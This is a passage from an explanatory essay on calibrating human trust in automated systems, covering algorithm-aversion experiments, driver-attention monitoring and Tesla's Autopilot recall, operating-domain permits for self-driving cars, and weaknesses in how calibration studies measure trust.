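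One simple remedy for undertrust is to let people adjust the machine's answer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) by asking participants to predict students' test results. When participants had to use a statistical model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust its predictions slightly, about 70% did. It made little difference whether they could move each prediction by 2, 5 or 10 percentiles, so they seem to have wanted some control but not a lot.

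People often make a better predictor's answers worse by changing them, but limiting the changes to 2 percentiles keeps the harm small. Participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average than those who couldn't, because more of them used it. This remedy suits forecasts better than driving, where a small change at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

### Monitoring drivers and restricting machines

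Carmakers can monitor drivers' attention instead of trying to correct their beliefs. Some systems detect hands on the wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. In 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 driver assistance systems and gave 11 systems a poor rating. Some cameras didn't detect that the driver's face was covered, and some systems were too slow to warn the driver.

Drivers also adapt to monitoring. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month, covering over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and receiving 3,858 warnings about their attention. They learned the timing of the warnings and responded just enough to stop them from escalating. A hand on the wheel met the car's requirement, but it didn't prove that the driver was watching the road.

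In December 2023, during the Autopilot investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add stronger warnings and checks. The NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and reported 20 crashes in cars with the updated software. The update therefore didn't solve the problem completely, but nobody can tell from the count whether the update reduced crashes without knowing how far those cars had driven.

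Approval by an outside body could help people who can't judge a machine for themselves. The survey of patients suggested that official approval makes people more willing to accept a medical AI. But people can become more accepting without their trust matching the machine's reliability any better, and a blanket approval would mislead them about a machine that works only in some conditions.

A permit can instead limit where the machine may operate. In 2023 California allowed Mercedes to sell a system that took over the driving on certain highways in daylight, at up to 40 mph. The permit excluded construction zones, heavy rain and fog. In the weather example, a machine that handed back wet jobs would reduce errors to 22 per 1,000, even if the user knew nothing about its weaknesses. The machine would still have to detect wet weather reliably, and the user would have to stay in practice for the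 jobs it handed back.

### What calibration studies measure

Benk and Sokol object that researchers often measure calibrated trust by counting how often people accept an AI's advice. This measure can be misleading. In the weather example, where 30% of jobs are done in wet weather, the user who always relies on the machine agrees with it every time and makes 67 errors, while the user who switches relies on it for 70% of jobs and makes 22. If a new display persuaded the second user to accept all of the machine's advice, agreement would rise and errors would triple.

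It is better to compare people's ratings with the machine's accuracy, as Ventura and colleagues did, but the ratings may not measure what their labels suggest. How much participants said they trusted a prediction correlated .87 with how accurate they thought it was and .93 with how trustworthy they rated it. Most participants apparently treated the three questions as nearly the same. The ratings also don't show whether participants would have acted on the prediction.

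Calibration studies also need a settled right answer, which many decisions lack. Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about the shortest path, gets caught in a storm with no shelter, and is injured. The hiker's trust in the AI's answer was justified, but the shortest path may have been the wrong thing to ask for.

Researchers can still test whether trust responds to evidence by changing how reliable the machine is and checking whether people rely on it less. Robinette and colleagues did this in the evacuation experiment by comparing people who had seen the robot get lost with people who hadn't, which would work even if nobody knew which exit was safer. Both groups followed the robot every time, so its earlier mistakes made no detectable difference. But only 13 people were in the group that saw the mistakes, so the experiment could have found no refusals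 even if as many as a fifth of such people would refuse to follow the robot.
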